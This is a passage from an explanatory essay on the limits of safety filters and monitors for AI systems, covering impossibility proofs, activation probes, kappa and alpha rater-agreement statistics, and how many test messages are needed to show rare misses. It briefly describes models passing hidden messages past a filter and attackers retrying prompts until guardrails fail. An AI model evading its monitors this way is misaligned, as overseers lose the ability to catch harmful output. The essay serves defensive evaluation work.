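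A filter as capable as the main model would reduce this gap. Ball and colleagues object that a company with such a filter could use it in place of the model, and would still have to make sure the filter was safe. But there can be good reasons to have both. For example, a separate filter can judge the model's actions without relying on its explanations, as Claude Code's filter does.

### What the theorems leave open

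None of these theorems gives an error rate for ordinary users. A customer asking about a parcel doesn't hide the question in a puzzle, and neither do most people who write about grief, so an operator still has to measure how often a filter fails on their messages.

Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may seem contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves took more than $60 million. They also argue that a filter imposed by an outside body, such as a regulator, would have to work for every model, so a single model that defeats it is enough to show that it fails this requirement.

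Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that the theorem about replies needs a hidden channel, through which the model passes a message that the measure of harm can read and the filter cannot. A model that did this without an attacker would fail their basic requirement that a system behave properly in normal use. They also prove that if a model meets its security definition and a filter meets its own, the combination meets both. This makes it reasonable to build the two separately, but it doesn't show how to build a secure filter. Villa and colleagues accept that such a filter may have to be about as complex as the model.

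Developers can also give the filter access to the model's internals. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests a probe that reads a model's internal activity. Before monitoring, outside testers had succeeded with 77 of 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. The probe still missed at least one success for 16 kinds.

In a June 2026 announcement, NIST, the US standards institute, describes a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof does not show how to find a prompt that gets through. Vassilev recommends constant testing, regular updates and plans for limiting the damage, so that finding a new attack costs more than attackers can afford.

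The theorems matter most in coding, where attackers have a motive and the output is often a program. Even there, a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on particular actions if it observes every action and can stop each one, as Amer and colleagues show. For example, a sandbox can block all network access without predicting what a program will do.

In customer service, many important rules are decidable, including limits on refunds, so ordinary code can enforce them exactly.

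The theorems are less relevant to emotional support, where few users try to defeat the filter. Amer and colleagues also consider texts that lead a reader to do harm, but their proof covers only a reader who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say it is not a theorem about persuasion. In practice, filtering is difficult because whether a reply helps someone may depend on what they do days later, and no filter can check that when the reply is written.

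### When clinicians disagree about the labels

A filter's measured accuracy depends on the labels in the test, and experts do not always agree on them. Two clinicians working with Lyu and colleagues labelled 94 messages and agreed on 80 of them (85%) about the need for a crisis resource. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

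Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. The clinicians' observed agreement of 85.1% and the reported κ of 0.59 imply a chance agreement of about 64%, because (0.851 − 0.638) ÷ (1 − 0.638) = 0.59. The clinicians agreed about as often, on 81 of the 94 messages, when they sorted the messages into seven categories. κ was higher, at 0.79, because with seven categories they would have agreed by chance only about a third of the time.

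Krippendorff's alpha (α) makes a similar correction and works with any number of raters:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Both statistics equal 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. In MindGuard's test set, all three psychologists agreed on 94.4% of messages, yet α was only 0.57 because nearly all the ratings were "safe". When three people split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so pairs disagreed about 3.7% of the time. Two ratings picked at random would have disagreed only about 8.7% of the time, so the observed disagreement was more than two fifths of what chance would produce. If half of the ratings had been "unsafe", chance disagreement would have been 50%, and the same 3.7% would have given an α of 0.93.

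Farinhas and colleagues attribute the low α to this imbalance, but it also reflects real disagreement about the messages that matter most. The psychologists split on about 64 messages, more than the 42 or so that the majority marked as unsafe. If every split was between "safe" and "unsafe", the published figures imply that all three psychologists marked only about 25 of those 42 as unsafe. The average psychologist would then have a recall of about 86% and a precision of about 70% against the majority vote, even though their own vote helped decide it.

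This puts a practical ceiling on a filter's score. A filter loses marks when it is right and the majority is wrong, and one that scores higher than the psychologists may only have learned the majority's habits. A difference of a few points between two filters on such a test is therefore weak evidence that one is better. When Lyu and colleagues recalculated their results with the second clinician's labels, one miss rate changed by 9.8 percentage points, although none of their conclusions reversed.

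Larger panels have the same problem. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports that experts rating ChatGPT's replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time. A support app can use this disagreement by keeping the individual votes. If clinicians are split over whether a message shows danger, showing a banner is better than ending the chat.

Labels are often easier to settle in coding and customer service than in emotional support. A test can show whether a password works, and a shop's records can show whether a return is late. But people still disagree about whether "clean up the PR" permits a force push, or whether a customer's message is rude enough to count as abuse.

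### Showing that misses are rare

Suppose a filter misses a share p of dangerous messages. If the misses are independent, the probability that it catches all of n dangerous messages is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a test with no misses, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

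p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a filter catches all 300 unsafe messages in a test, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of such messages. MindGuard's test had only about 42 unsafe messages, so even with a perfect score, its true miss rate could plausibly have been as high as 7%.

The n in this formula includes only dangerous messages, and an operator may have to label a huge number of others to find that many. The table shows roughly how many randomly chosen messages would contain 299 dangerous ones at three base rates used earlier.

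| Where the base rate comes from | Base rate | Messages to label |
|---|---|---|
| Test conversations with a mental health chatbot | 3.7% | 8,100 |
| Typing by high-risk teenagers | 0.44% | 68,000 |
| All ChatGPT messages | 0.05% | 600,000 |

At 20 seconds per message, one clinician would need about 380 hours to label 68,000 messages. Even a filter with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, could fail the test, because it would have only a 22% chance of catching all 299 dangerous messages. If it missed one, the operator would need 473 dangerous messages to support the same claim.

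Labelling errors make the task harder still. If clinicians wrongly marked 0.1% of the harmless messages as dangerous, the 68,000 messages would include about 68 such errors. A perfect filter would let these through and appear to miss nearly a fifth of the messages labelled dangerous.

Messages from the same person are not independent either. Bloom and colleagues had 749 suicide-related entries, far more than 299, but from only 22 teenagers. A filter that caught every entry might still fail with another teenager who uses different slang. The rule of three, applied to people instead of entries, implies that such a filter could plausibly fail for about 13% of similar teenagers.

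Instead of labelling randomly chosen messages, operators can use another filter to look for dangerous ones, but they will not find messages that both filters miss. They can also write test cases. *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that OpenAI uses high-risk test prompts as well as real data because high-risk conversations are rare. These tests can show whether a model handles difficult cases, but the results may not hold for the way real users write.

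Testers can write test cases more easily for coding, since they can create dangerous commands and run them in a sandbox. But attackers can choose their methods and try again. If a filter misses 1% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of getting past it within 69 tries. A low miss rate is therefore most useful if the system also limits repeated attempts.

A shop can create test cases for its filter by turning correct replies into false promises, and it can learn from real misses because each one usually costs a limited amount of money. An emotional support app cannot wait for misses to reveal its filter's weaknesses. An operator of such an app who reports that a test found no misses should also report how many dangerous messages the test contained and how many people wrote them.
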